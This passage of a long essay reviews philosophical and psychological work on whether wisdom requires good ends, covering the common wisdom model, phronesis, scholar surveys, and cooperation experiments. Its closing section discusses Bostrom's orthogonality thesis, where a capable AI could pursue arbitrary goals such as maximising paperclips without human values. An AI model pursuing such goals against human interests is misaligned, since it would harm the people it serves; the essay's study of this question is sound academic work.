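Lees and Young's main complaint is that the paper never explains how the two components are related. In some places it seems to treat them as independent, which would mean that some people have good intentions but little metacognition, while others have plenty of metacognition but no moral aspirations. Lees and Young call the second group "Machiavellian-like social manipulators". In other places the paper implies that moral aspirations drive people to use metacognition. In still others it says that people need metacognition to carry out their moral aspirations, and that metacognition can override the impulse to protect one's own interests.

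The definition is consistent with the possibility of manipulators, just as defining a widow as a woman whose spouse has died is consistent with many women having living husbands. Under the common wisdom model, a manipulator can be described as having one of the two things wisdom requires, and this description fits the fraud's adviser well.

A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't say how its components affect one another, so it is consistent with three possibilities. If moral aspirations drive people to consider other viewpoints, someone without them should be worse at it, and there should be few skilled manipulators. If considering other viewpoints makes people less selfish, there should again be few skilled manipulators, but teachers who want to increase wisdom should start by teaching students to consider other viewpoints. If the components are independent, there may be as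 many manipulators as wise people, and teachers will have to cultivate each component separately.

Lees and Young propose adding theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They argue that the man at the station could hardly have realized that loyalty mattered without imagining how his friend would see it. They also cite research linking this ability to moral judgement, and they expect wise people to be more accurate about others' thoughts and feelings, though in 2020 they knew of no study that had tested this directly. They are probably right about the man at the station, but adding theory of mind would not exclude the manipulator, who depends on that ability and lacks concern for the people he uses it on.

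The researchers who proposed the model replied to their critics in the same journal. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, they defended leaving out emotions on the grounds that perspectival metacognition already covers managing one's emotions and that empathy is more or less the same as taking another's perspective. On morality, they said they preferred an approach based on virtues to one based on rules or consequences. Kristjánsson and colleagues report that the reply otherwise only referred back to the original description of the model.

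The researchers who wrote the reply defending the common definition also disagreed among themselves about its moral half. Ardelt wanted the moral component to include compassionate love, Grossmann conceded that it "remains underspecified", and Brienza doubted "whether wisdom requires moral grounding, even in theory".

### The case for phronesis

Kristjánsson and colleagues, a team of philosophers and psychologists, think psychologists should go back to Aristotle. They admire the common wisdom model but call its moral aspirations "empty". A person could balance interests by following a sense of justice, sticking to legal rights and duties, trading favours, or doing what his group expects. Only some of these seem admirable, and the model doesn't specify which it refers to.

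They argue that calling wise people "prosocial" doesn't help, because prosocial behaviour is just behaviour that benefits others. A man who unthinkingly gives to charity because his friend does is prosocial but not particularly moral. Moral behaviour may also not be prosocial, as when a woman's justified anger upsets the person who cheated her.

They propose a model of phronesis with four functions:

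- noticing what matters morally in a situation;
- deciding between virtues that conflict, such as honesty and compassion;
- understanding what a good life consists of, which they call a blueprint;
- bringing one's emotions into line with good reasons.

Kristjánsson and colleagues think that their model explains why wise people act and that the common wisdom model doesn't, because considering other viewpoints gives nobody a motive to do anything. In their model, the motives come partly from the separate virtues, since a just person wants people to get what they deserve, and partly from the blueprint, since understanding a good life motivates a person to live one. Philosophers of moral motivation dispute this last claim. Kristjánsson and colleagues assume it, so their model isn't evidence that the adviser who feels nothing for the pensioners fails to understand what a good life is.

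Kristjánsson and colleagues also say openly that there are moral facts, and criticize psychologists who hide their own values behind words such as "maturity" or "adaptiveness". The criticism is fair, because anyone who calls a person mature for being able to postpone gratification has already decided that postponing it is good. But believing that moral facts exist doesn't tell a researcher what they are. Kristjánsson and colleagues rightly leave out Aristotle's views on the inferiority of women and non-Greeks, which they call unacceptable today and unnecessary to his ethics. But they add that authors should adapt his philosophy to the norms of their own time and place. That is an odd thing to say about facts, and a slave owner could have given the same reason for keeping those views in.

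Definitions of wisdom that require good ends differ on which ends count and which means are acceptable. Kristjánsson and colleagues allow that compassion may sometimes require a white lie, so, unlike Sternberg, they might call Ruth wise when she invents the bank's rule.

In a pilot study of its model, the team measured the four functions with questionnaires and performance tasks and found, as predicted, that all four were related to a single underlying factor. People who had more of this factor also scored higher on a measure of prosocial behaviour. If other researchers get the same result, it would partly answer the worry about stipulation by suggesting that the qualities in the definition tend to occur together. It would not show that they always do, so there could still be a villain who has the other qualities but lacks good ends.

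The authors chose prosocial behaviour as a stand-in for moral behaviour, although they argue that the two are different. They define phronesis partly by moral motives, so if they also measured moral action by its motives, they would be using well-motivated action to explain well-motivated action. They therefore recommend recording what people do without asking why. This avoids the circularity, but it also means that a swindler who gives generously to charity to win investors' trust would count as evidence for the model.

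### Can the skills come without the ends?

Glück gives a different reason for including good ends, based on the problems that call for wisdom rather than on the meaning of the word. In these problems, people have conflicting goals and no solution is clearly best. Her "elephant model", developed with Weststrate, lists six qualities that such problems require: a wish to understand things in depth, concern for a greater good, the ability to handle emotions, knowledge of life, awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, and willingness to reflect on oneself. She says that someone who only wants to win may settle a conflict for now, but a solution lasts only if it strikes a reasonable balance between everyone involved.

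This is a causal claim, so evidence can count against it, and some already does. A landowner who evicts his tenants and pulls down their cottages has solved his dispute with them permanently, and many one-sided arrangements have lasted for generations. Glück could rightly answer that the tenants' problem isn't solved, but then "solved" means "solved fairly", and the definition again includes concern for others.

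Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari agree that wisdom is oriented towards a common or greater good, but they disagree about how people acquire this orientation. Glück says that schools can certainly teach the thinking skills, but that it may be harder to teach people which goals those skills should serve. She thinks wanting to work towards a greater good may be the hardest part of wisdom to train in adults. If so, a course in wisdom could produce very able people who still put their own interests first.

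Ferrari disagrees. He thinks selfish people are mistaken about their own interests, and borrows the Dalai Lama's phrase "wise self-interest". His example is people without children who don't want to pay for public schools. They forget that they will deal every day with people who went to those schools, and that their own lives will be worse if those people are badly educated. Once they see this, he thinks, they will have a reason to care about the greater good.

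That is a good argument for paying school taxes. It works less well on a fraudster who plans to be abroad when the payments stop, because he will never have to deal with the pensioners again. Ferrari would need to show that the fraudster is worse off in some other way, as Plato tried to.

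## Surveys of what scholars and laypeople mean by wisdom

The organisers of the International Wisdom Summit asked 135 scholars in August and September 2021 how wisdom and morality are related. Sixty-two were professors, and the rest were postdocs or students. Respondents could name several fields, and 41% chose social psychology, 30% moral psychology and 21% moral philosophy. About a third said they studied wisdom itself.

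Respondents chose whether morality is sufficient for wisdom, necessary for it, a precursor to it, or just relevant to it. They then answered the same question about what wisdom does for morality. The organisers recorded "unrelated" for anyone who agreed with none of these. The main results were:

- Almost half said that morality is necessary for wisdom. Significantly fewer said that wisdom is necessary for morality.
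- About a quarter called morality a precursor to wisdom.
- Hardly anyone thought morality was sufficient for wisdom, but about a sixth thought wisdom was sufficient for morality.

The first and last results are hard to reconcile. If morality is necessary for wisdom, then everyone who is wise is moral, so wisdom is sufficient for morality. Yet almost half the sample said that morality is necessary for wisdom, while only a sixth said that wisdom is sufficient for morality. Some respondents may have taken "sufficient" to mean that wisdom causes a person to be moral, and others may have used "necessary" to mean only that morality matters a great deal. We therefore can't conclude that almost half of these scholars would refuse to call the fraud's adviser wise.

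Those who called morality a precursor could accept Whitcomb's fallen angel, because someone might need to be good to become wise but not to stay wise. The organisers guess that those who think wisdom is sufficient for morality may have in mind a person who behaves well out of self-interest, since cheating people brings punishment in the long run. Such a person would act morally without having good ends.

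### What the scholars said in their own words

Among the 77 respondents who added comments, those who thought morality was necessary for wisdom were more likely to describe morality as part of wisdom and to say that one always requires the other. Those who disagreed were more likely to say that wisdom often, but not always, leads to morality. The first group seems to be defining wisdom and the second describing its effects, so they may disagree less than their answers suggest. These are only tendencies in a small set of comments, and fewer than a fifth of the comments mentioned wisdom leading to morality.

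The organisers also asked whether wisdom depends on moral intentions or on moral actions. Of the 92 people who answered, more than half said it depends on intentions, and somewhat fewer than half said it depends on actions. Some volunteered that morality depends on wisdom. The difference between the two figures suggests that scholars are more willing to deny wisdom to the adviser who doesn't care about the pensioners than to someone like Athena, who has good intentions but doesn't act on them. But the organisers defined intentions as both desires and beliefs, so their results don't separate caring about what is good from knowing what is good.

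When 107 respondents chose the characteristics most central to their own definitions of wisdom, they most often picked open-mindedness, the pursuit of truth and humility about what one knows. Sympathy or compassion came in the next group, along with knowledge gained from experience. The fraud's adviser could easily be open-minded and humble about what he knows. But scholars can think morality is necessary for wisdom without thinking it is the most distinctive trait of wise people.

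### Differences between fields

Most moral philosophers and wisdom researchers in the sample said that morality is necessary for wisdom. Social, moral and personality psychologists and cognitive scientists were less likely to say so. The organisers wonder whether people who study morality or wisdom like to think that the two belong together. The first group may also have read more Aristotle, who held that practical wisdom requires virtue. A small group of moral philosophers and wisdom researchers was also more likely than others to say that wisdom is sufficient for morality, which follows from the claim that morality is necessary for wisdom.

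The differences between fields are uncertain. Many respondents belonged to more than one field, so the groups overlap. In a separate analysis, the organisers found no significant difference between respondents who had done research on wisdom and those who hadn't. They report identical statistics for research on morality, so they probably pasted one set in twice. More than half of professors called morality necessary, a higher share than among junior researchers, but this difference wasn't significant either.

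The organisers say their sample is probably biased because they ran the survey only in English. They also ran it during a pandemic and at the start of term, when many academics ignore questionnaires. The results are reasonable evidence that scholars are divided, but weak evidence of the exact proportions.

An earlier survey helped to produce the common wisdom model. According to *Wisdom in the digital age*, it concerned how researchers understand and measure wisdom, and the most common features were moral aspirations and some aspects of metacognition. These features could be common without being necessary for wisdom.

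The same problem affects a 2010 survey that Glück describes in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*. Thirty experts rated how important 47 characteristics were to wisdom, on a scale from 1 to 9. "Ethical conduct" and openness to new experience both scored 8.2, and recognizing the limits of one's knowledge scored 8.8. Hardly anyone would conclude from the score for openness that a person who always holidays in the same village can't be wise. So the score for ethical conduct doesn't show that a villain can't be wise.

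Glück also objects that the 2020 model contains only what most respondents could agree on, and that it is hard to tell from an anonymous survey which schools of thought they came from. Agreement about morality was limited. Of the 43 people in the 2021 survey who knew the model, most of those who commented favourably approved of its account of metacognition. Some complained that it covered morality too little, and others that morality is irrelevant to wisdom.

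### Whom ordinary people call wise

How laypeople use the word "wise" also matters. *Wisdom and value orientations*, by Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher, cites studies by Paulhus and colleagues (2002) and by Weststrate, Ferrari and Ardelt (2016) on whom people typically name as wise. The examples include Gandhi, Jesus and Martin Luther King, who all worked peacefully for other people's well-being. But the subtitle of the 2016 study lists three types of wise person, "practical, philosophical, and benevolent", so people may consider some examples wise for reasons other than kindness.

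These famous people may not have been as good as their admirers think. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* warns that popular beliefs about Solomon or Gandhi may have little to do with the real men. That would be a problem for learning what wise people are like, but it matters less for learning what the word means. If people call Solomon wise because of a legend, we can learn from the legend what they mean by "wise".

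In 2008, Glück's team asked the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate wise people, shortly after the province's right-wing governor, Jörg Haider, died in a car crash. Some of the nominees had been close to Haider. Glück and her colleagues considered his circle corrupt and xenophobic, and would never have called its members wise. They began to wonder whether they were projecting their own politics onto wisdom.

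These nominations don't show that the callers thought bad people could be wise. Many Carinthians still describe how Haider helped people who approached him at public events and how he remembered their stories years later. The callers may have thought that his associates were good people. If so, they shared the researchers' view that wise people are good but disagreed with them about who was good.

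The researchers then had people complete a values questionnaire twice, once for themselves and once as a very wise person would. The values included benevolence (caring about one's own group) and universalism (caring about people in general and about nature). In a study of 187 people, the half who cared less about benevolence imagined that a wise person would care about it much more than they did. The half who cared more about power imagined that a wise person would care about it much less. So people weren't simply attributing their own values to a wise person.

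In a later study of 356 people, participants on the left, in the centre and on the right all ranked benevolence, universalism and self-direction (the freedom to choose one's own course) as a wise person's top three values. Left-wing participants put universalism first, while the others put benevolence first. Right-wing participants also rated power and achievement as more important to a wise person than the other participants did. So people with different politics associate wisdom with good ends, but they disagree, as philosophers do, about how far a wise person's concern should extend.

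All of these participants lived in German-speaking countries, and many were students. A more basic limitation is that they were describing an ideal. Most people asked to imagine an ideal surgeon would probably imagine a kind one, but surgeons don't have to be kind by definition.

### Reflection and care in twelve countries

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, studied 16 samples, including people in Morocco, India, Peru and Slovakia. Participants compared pairs drawn from ten people, including a doctor, a scientist, a teacher, a religious person, a 12-year-old and themselves. For each of 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, they judged which of the two would be more likely to show it when facing a hard choice with no clear answer. They then rated how wise each person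 was.

Two dimensions explained most of the judgements in every region. The first, which the researchers called reflective orientation, includes thinking before acting, logic, self-control and learning from experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring for others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognizing that one might be wrong. Reflective orientation had a correlation of 0.47 with ratings of wisdom, and socio-emotional awareness had a correlation of 0.23.

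Among people who seemed equally reflective, those who seemed more socio-emotionally aware usually got slightly lower ratings for wisdom. For example, participants thought the scientist and the teacher were about equally reflective and the teacher more caring, but they rated the scientist wiser. Socio-emotional awareness raised the ratings a little only among the most reflective people. The researchers conclude that reflection seems to be necessary for being considered wise, and that care helps only people who are reflective enough. They suggest that we may admire someone who gives to everybody who asks without thinking that person wise.

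This result supports the neutral sense of wisdom less strongly than it seems to. Socio-emotional awareness and reflection had a correlation of 0.69, so the negative effect depends on the few ways in which the two differed, and it might have changed with a different set of ten people. The effect was not significant in three of the eight regions.

The study also provides little evidence about villains, because the researchers mostly chose familiar examples of wise people, plus some ordinary people for contrast. According to the Templeton Foundation's *Wise Guise*, one of the 19 characteristics was maximizing the benefit for one's own group "regardless of the cost for others". That describes the adviser who would do anything for his client while strangers lose their savings. But participants only judged whether, say, the teacher was more likely to do this than the 75-year-old, not how wise someone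 who did it would be. Socio-emotional awareness isn't the same as goodness either, because it includes noticing other people's facial and bodily expressions, and a fraudster needs to be good at that.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a study that asks laypeople directly whether an immoral person can be wise. In 2020, Glück proposed a similar study in which researchers would vary the details of short stories about someone handling a difficult situation. For example, participants might rate how wise the same behaviour was when it came from "cold" calculation or from compassion.

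The experiment would need careful design, because people tend to think less of someone's abilities when they know he is immoral. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) describes four experiments, with 1,418 participants, on how impressions of morality and ability affect each other. In earlier work, people rated immoral characters as less competent largely because they assumed that such characters were bad at understanding others. The effect disappeared when the experimenters described the characters as very good at understanding others.

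So if participants said that the fraud's adviser was unwise, they might only be doubting his judgement. A better experiment would describe the two advisers as equally perceptive and check that participants believed it. If participants then rated the advisers' judgement equally but still thought the town's adviser wiser, they would be counting the other adviser's bad ends directly against his wisdom. If they rated both advisers equally wise, that would suggest that people usually treat wickedness as a sign of poor judgement and not as incompatible with wisdom.

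Researchers have run similar experiments on happiness. *True Happiness* presents five studies and concludes that moral value is one of the criteria people use when they call someone happy. The researchers checked that participants were not simply assuming that immoral people feel worse, or that people get what they deserve. Other researchers have since concluded from their own experiments that the ordinary idea of happiness is mostly not a moral one. A first experiment on wisdom might not settle the question either.

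*Virtues disunited and the folk psychology of character* reports an experiment suggesting that ordinary people expect virtues to go together within one area of life but not across a person's whole character. If they think of wisdom in the same way, they might call a judge wise even though she neglects her children, but hesitate to call the fraud's adviser wise, because his intelligence and his wrongdoing are both part of his work.

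If nine in ten people in the experiment refused to call a perceptive villain wise, that would be strong evidence that the demanding sense is the ordinary one. It would also be a problem for Whitcomb, who relies on readers finding it natural to call Mephistopheles wise. But psychologists could still have good reasons to use the word differently. Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher doubt that popular ideas should be the "gold standard" for measures of wisdom, since most people see only the outward behavior of wise people. And even a unanimous result would not show whether people who judge well tend to have good ends.

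## Studies of whether wise thinking and good conduct go together

To find out whether people who judge well tend to have good ends, researchers have to measure judgement and ends separately. Suppose a psychologist writes a wisdom scale with five questions about judgement, such as whether people look for facts they may have missed, and five about compassion. She then gives four people ten euros each and lets them donate as much as they like.

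| | Judgement (out of 5) | Compassion (out of 5) | Wisdom score | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 6 | €2 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 10 | €10 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 2 | €2 |
| David | 1 | 5 | 6 | €10 |

A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Here the correlation between wisdom scores and donations is 0.71, so the psychologist concludes that wise people are generous. But the whole correlation comes from the compassion questions, since the two good judges gave €12 in total, the same as the two bad ones. Researchers can't use a scale that gives points for compassion to find out whether wisdom brings compassion.

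### Sorting the measures

Existing wisdom scales differ in how much moral content they have. According to *How to measure wisdom*, the popular measures represent very different theories of wisdom. Some are questionnaires that people answer about themselves, while others ask people to think aloud about a problem and have trained raters score the answers.

In one part of *Wisdom and value orientations*, Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher compared several measures of wisdom with the values of 170 people from Carinthia, including 47 whom members of the public had nominated as wise. The table sorts four of the measures by how much moral content they have.

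| Measure | What earns a high score | Moral content | Correlation with valuing benevolence | Correlation with valuing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Wanting to understand life deeply, reflecting on oneself, compassion | A lot | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | Relying less on outside things for one's identity, feeling connected to the world | Some | 0.22 | −0.33 |
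| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Difficult experiences, reflecting on the past, openness, humour, handling emotions | Very little | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Berlin model (thinking aloud) | Knowledge of life, seeing its contexts, tolerating other values, managing uncertainty | Very little | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Only the correlations in the first two rows were reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. We would expect this if the moral questions were producing the correlations. The two measures with little moral content provide slight evidence that wise people care less about power, and almost none that they care more about others.

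However, the researchers scored the Berlin task for fewer than 90 people, so they could easily have missed a modest link. They also interviewed people about a serious conflict in their own lives, and ratings of those interviews correlated with benevolence at 0.22, about as strongly as the questionnaires in the first two rows. But the raters used criteria from four theories, one of which includes compassion. An earlier study by Kunzmann and Baltes, which also used the Berlin criteria, did find a link: people who scored well cared more about their friends' well-being, society and the environment.

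Glück and her colleagues suggest that measures with no questions about other people may be missing an important part of wisdom. That may be true of wisdom as most people imagine it. But if researchers discard measures because they don't correlate with benevolence, the measures they keep will correlate with it.

*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) combines the results of many studies on how wisdom relates to age, intelligence, well-being, self-esteem, narcissism, the wish to look good to others, and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness. It singles out openness to experience and well-being, especially personal growth, as correlates of wisdom in both questionnaires and performance tests. The fraud's adviser could be curious, contented and still developing as a person. None of the listed variables measures how people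 behave, and the common model of wisdom that the paper starts from already includes moral aspirations.

### Wise reasoning and cooperation

*Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, 2017) avoided most of these problems by using a largely neutral measure and observing what people did with money. The researchers recruited 634 people online to play a "public goods game" in groups of four strangers. Each player received 40 cents and could put any amount of it into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among the four.

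If everyone contributes 40 cents, everyone leaves with 80. If one player keeps his 40 cents while the others contribute theirs, he leaves with a dollar. If only one player contributes, he leaves with 20 cents. Each cent a player contributes returns only half a cent to him, so he always earns more by keeping his money.

The researchers told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to think for at least ten, and gave the rest no time instructions. To measure wise reasoning, they asked players to recall a recent difficult episode with a friend and say how much they had considered other viewpoints, expected things to change, recognized the limits of their knowledge, looked for a compromise, and seen the situation as an outsider would.

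Among the 200 players whom the researchers told to wait, those who reported wiser reasoning contributed more. In the other two groups, wise reasoning and contributions were unrelated. Grossmann and his colleagues conclude that wise reasoners are no more generous than anyone else when they act spontaneously but, unlike other people, don't become more selfish when they think first.

The result probably doesn't come only from looking for a compromise, the closest thing to a moral item in this measure. Among the players who waited, that item had a correlation of 0.19 with contributions. Taking an outsider's view had the same correlation, and expecting things to change had one of 0.18, though neither has much to do with kindness. Intellectual humility, which many scholars consider central to wisdom, had a correlation of only 0.10, too small to be reliable in a group of this size.

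The next two experiments changed how people thought, instead of measuring how they usually think. In one, 547 people thought about the game either in the first person or using their own name and "he" or "she". In the other, 464 people saw a banner at the top of the screen reading either "bird's-eye view" or "here and now". In both experiments, people who took longer to decide contributed less, but only if they were thinking in the first person or had seen "here and now". Taking an outsider's view seemed to prevent this decline.

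Because the researchers assigned the viewpoints at random, these experiments are better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. But in the first experiment they did not assign how long people took. In the second, they told 204 people to wait at least ten seconds, which had no direct effect on contributions under either banner. So the result depends on how long people chose to take, and people who hesitate may differ from people who don't. For instance, they may be torn between keeping the money and giving it, and slower players did tend to choose middling amounts.

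There is also some doubt that thinking makes people selfish. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* reports that a set of 21 independent experiments failed to reproduce an influential finding that people cooperate more under time pressure. Grossmann and his colleagues could still be right that wise reasoners who stop to think give more than others who do the same. But in their first experiment, the evidence that waiting mattered more for some people than for others was borderline when they compared all three groups.

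The reported effects of wise reasoning are small to moderate, between 0.17 and 0.44 standard deviations. If two groups differ by 0.44 standard deviations, a person chosen at random from the higher group will score higher than one from the lower group about 62 times in 100, and lower about 38 times.

The researchers also asked people in the third experiment what had guided their decision. Those who mentioned moral ideas, or who wrote in terms of "we", contributed more. Among people who took an outsider's view, those who thought more also used more moral language. The proposed explanation is that stepping back reminds people of their ideals, such as being fair. If so, the effect depends on their already having such ideals. For example, if Ruth is about to transfer her uncle's money to herself and imagines how a neighbour would see her, she may stop if she wants to be fair. If she only wants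 the money, she may just hide what she is doing.

### Cooperation and self-interest

Even if wise reasoners cooperate more, they may do so only because cheating doesn't pay in the long run.

The players in the public goods game were anonymous and played only once, which counts against this explanation. The effect of wise reasoning appeared among the roughly 460 players who understood the rules well enough to say which choice earned most for the group and which earned most for the individual, so they knew that giving would cost them money. But Grossmann and his colleagues suggest that people who take an outsider's view may think of the game as one of many similar situations to come, where a habit of cooperating could benefit them. Cooperating also cost little, since a player who put in all 40 cents ended up only 20 cents worse off than if he had kept them.

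Other researchers distinguish "pure" cooperation, which costs the person who cooperates, from "strategic" cooperation, which benefits them in the end. *A quantitative description* mentions an analysis of many experiments which suggests that deliberation reduces pure cooperation but not strategic cooperation, and brain-scanning studies in which selfish players cooperated when they had an incentive to. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, similarly argue that thinking makes people adjust to whatever serves their interests in a given situation, so it doesn't reduce cooperation when cooperating benefits them.

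The fraudster in the share scheme cooperates strategically. He pays his first investors promptly and in full because news of it will spread, and his adviser would tell him to. Anyone who watched him for only the first few months would record excellent conduct.

Researchers could distinguish strategic cooperation from concern for others by having people play the game for ten rounds and telling them which round is the last. A purely strategic player has a reason to cooperate in the early rounds, since the others may respond in kind, but not in the tenth. If wise reasoners were more generous only through the ninth round, their wisdom would look like patience and foresight. If they were also more generous in the tenth, this would be better evidence that they care about the other players. Grossmann and his colleagues recommend testing games with several rounds.

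### Does virtue make people reason better?

Good ends might also lead to good reasoning. In *The Wisdom in Virtue*, Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017) studied "Solomon's paradox", the tendency to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about one's own, as King Solomon did. They thought that people who pursue virtue might reason equally well about both.

In one study, 267 Canadian students were asked to think of a relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's. They rated how useful various strategies, such as considering whether the other person might be right, would be for resolving the conflict. On average they rated the strategies higher for a friend's conflict (3.99 out of 5) than for their own (3.70). But the more strongly students said they pursued virtue, the more useful they thought the strategies were for their own conflicts, and those who said they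 pursued it most rated the strategies about equally for both.

The researchers then repeated the study with 356 American adults, each of whom described both kinds of conflict. People who pursued virtue again thought more highly of wise reasoning, and the link was moderate. The special advantage for their own conflicts was smaller. The researchers first reported it as statistically significant but later corrected the paper to say it was not.

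Huynh and colleagues also tried to strengthen some participants' virtuous motives by having them affirm their values, but this made no difference to how people rated the strategies. Only this part of the research could have shown that virtue improves reasoning. Its failure to do so doesn't show that virtue has no effect, because participants reported their pursuit of virtue before the exercise, so we can't tell from their answers whether it made them more virtuous. Huynh and colleagues say that nobody should use their results to argue that virtue fosters wisdom.

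Their measure of virtue is also oddly undemanding. Participants rated their agreement with five statements, saying that they would like to:

- pursue excellence or a personal ideal;
- contribute to others or the surrounding world;
- do what they believe in;
- use the best in themselves;
- develop a skill, learn something or gain insight.

Only the second statement mentions anyone else. The fraud's adviser could strongly agree with the other four, since he takes pride in his work and is always learning. The study is therefore better evidence that ambitious, self-improving people value wise reasoning than that kind people do. Participants also rated how useful the strategies were, which is weak evidence of whether they use those strategies in an argument with a friend.

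If Huynh's team and Grossmann's are both right, good ends and good reasoning strengthen each other, as they do for Ruth's brother Tom on Aristotle's account. But a common cause could also explain both sets of results. For example, a patient parent might have taught a child both kindness and the habit of thinking before speaking.

### Conduct outside the laboratory

An Auburn University dissertation on behaviour at work, *Wisdom: A Virtue or a Vice?*, reports two studies, one of 136 students and one of 417 American employees who answered questions on three occasions. In both, wisdom scores predicted moral disengagement even after allowing for agreeableness, honesty and other traits. Moral disengagement means making excuses, such as "everybody does it", that let one do wrong without feeling bad. Among the employees, wisdom also predicted misconduct through moral disengagement, presumably because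 wiser employees made fewer excuses.

Some of this misconduct harmed the employer, but some was "pro-organizational", meaning it was done on the employer's behalf, such as misleading a customer to protect the firm. The second kind is more relevant to the fraud's adviser, who is loyal to his client. The dissertation also tests whether the link between wisdom and moral thinking depends on how much people care about being moral, and finds no evidence that it does. If it doesn't, wisdom might discourage excuses even in people who care little about being good. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, and a villain like the adviser, who feels nothing for the pensioners, doesn't need excuses.

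Tests of phronesis have the opposite problem from the adviser's case, because they include morality in what they measure. All four functions in the model that Kristjánsson and colleagues tested concern morality or the good life, so the link they found with prosocial behaviour can't show whether skill in judgement brings good conduct. It is still useful for checking whether people who notice moral problems and have moral motives also act on them, since many people don't.

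Nearly all of this research is also limited because, as Glück points out in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, no researcher has put people into real difficult situations to see how wise they are. She admits that she could probably give a wise-sounding answer to any problem someone described to her, yet at home and in meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza and colleagues tried to get closer to real life by asking about particular situations, because they think questionnaires that ask people about themselves in general are biased. But people still have to remember the situation honestly, and a man who cheated his brother may remember listening carefully to both sides.

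### Skilled reasoners with bad ends

We can't learn from an average whether wise villains exist. The highest correlation between wisdom and benevolence in the Carinthian study was 0.26. If both qualities follow a bell curve, about 42 of every 100 people in the top half for wisdom will be in the bottom half for benevolence. Most of those 42 will be decent people who care a little less than average about their friends and relations, but a correlation of this size is easily compatible with some of them being like the fraud's adviser.

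To find a wise person with bad ends, researchers would have to look for people whose bad ends are settled and test their reasoning. Psychologists who study people with unpleasant characters often measure the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. *Personality Traits as Predictors of Malevolent Creative Ideation in Offenders* describes the common core of these traits as callous manipulation. The paper is part of the research on malevolent creativity, which is inventiveness used to do harm. These researchers don't assume that a creative person must be good, so they can ask which people use their creativity to hurt others.

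Studies of the same question about wisdom are hard to find. Dong and colleagues counted 720 articles on wisdom since 2010, and their review covers narcissism but not the other two traits. Narcissism is the trait least like the adviser's. A narcissist thinks too highly of himself, which would impair his judgement and make him less wise even on the neutral view. A cold, modest manipulator would be a better test.

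A useful study might compare convicted fraudsters with honest people of the same age, education and intelligence. Researchers would ask both groups for advice on a stranger's problem, such as whether an elderly mother should move in with her son. Raters who didn't know which group each answer came from would score only the quality of the reasoning. If the fraudsters did worse, this would support Aristotle's claim that vice clouds judgement, though the effects of prison might explain the result instead. If some fraudsters did as well as the best of the honest group, defenders of the neutral sense could cite real people instead of fictional characters like Mephistopheles.

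However, the fraudsters would all be people who got caught. A fraudster with excellent judgement is more likely to have stopped before being caught, and would have no reason to volunteer.

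## What AI researchers mean by a wise machine

Engineers can give a computer program a goal and then make the program better at reaching it, so they have a practical reason to ask whether a more capable program would also come to have better goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we can't assume it would, because an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the right angle between the axes of a graph, because he thinks a possible agent could sit almost anywhere on a graph of intelligence against goals.

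Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An AI's final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like these than one with human-like values. He allows that some combinations may not work. A very simple program might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a program with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

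Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, which is very close to what Aristotle called cleverness. According to *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, the word has too many connotations, and "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be better. Aristotle could accept the orthogonality thesis without changing his mind about wisdom, since he already thought that cleverness can serve any goal.

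Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers define it to include good ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning.

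One might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good, and that anyone who really knows what is good is moved to pursue it. Bostrom could reply, with Hume, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. But he doesn't need Hume to be right, because there are other ways for the thesis to be true:

- The machine might have other desires that are strong enough to outweigh whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do.
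- It might plan superbly without ever acquiring those beliefs, if grasping moral facts takes some further ability.
- It might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

Someone who uses "wise" in the demanding sense could welcome the second possibility, because a machine that planned superbly but couldn't grasp what is good would be clever but not wise, as Aristotle would expect. Bostrom concludes only that a superintelligent machine need not share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility and indifference to possessions. He doesn't discuss whether a machine without those values could be wise. His thesis is also about what is possible, so it doesn't establish how often great intelligence and bad goals would occur together in the machines people build.

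### Wisdom as a set of strategies

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, propose that AI should be wise as well as intelligent. The team of eleven psychologists and computer scientists includes Igor Grossmann, who ran the public goods experiments, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which nobody can solve by calculation. A problem can be intractable because it involves values that can't be measured on one scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes or say how likely they are, or because the calculation would take too long.

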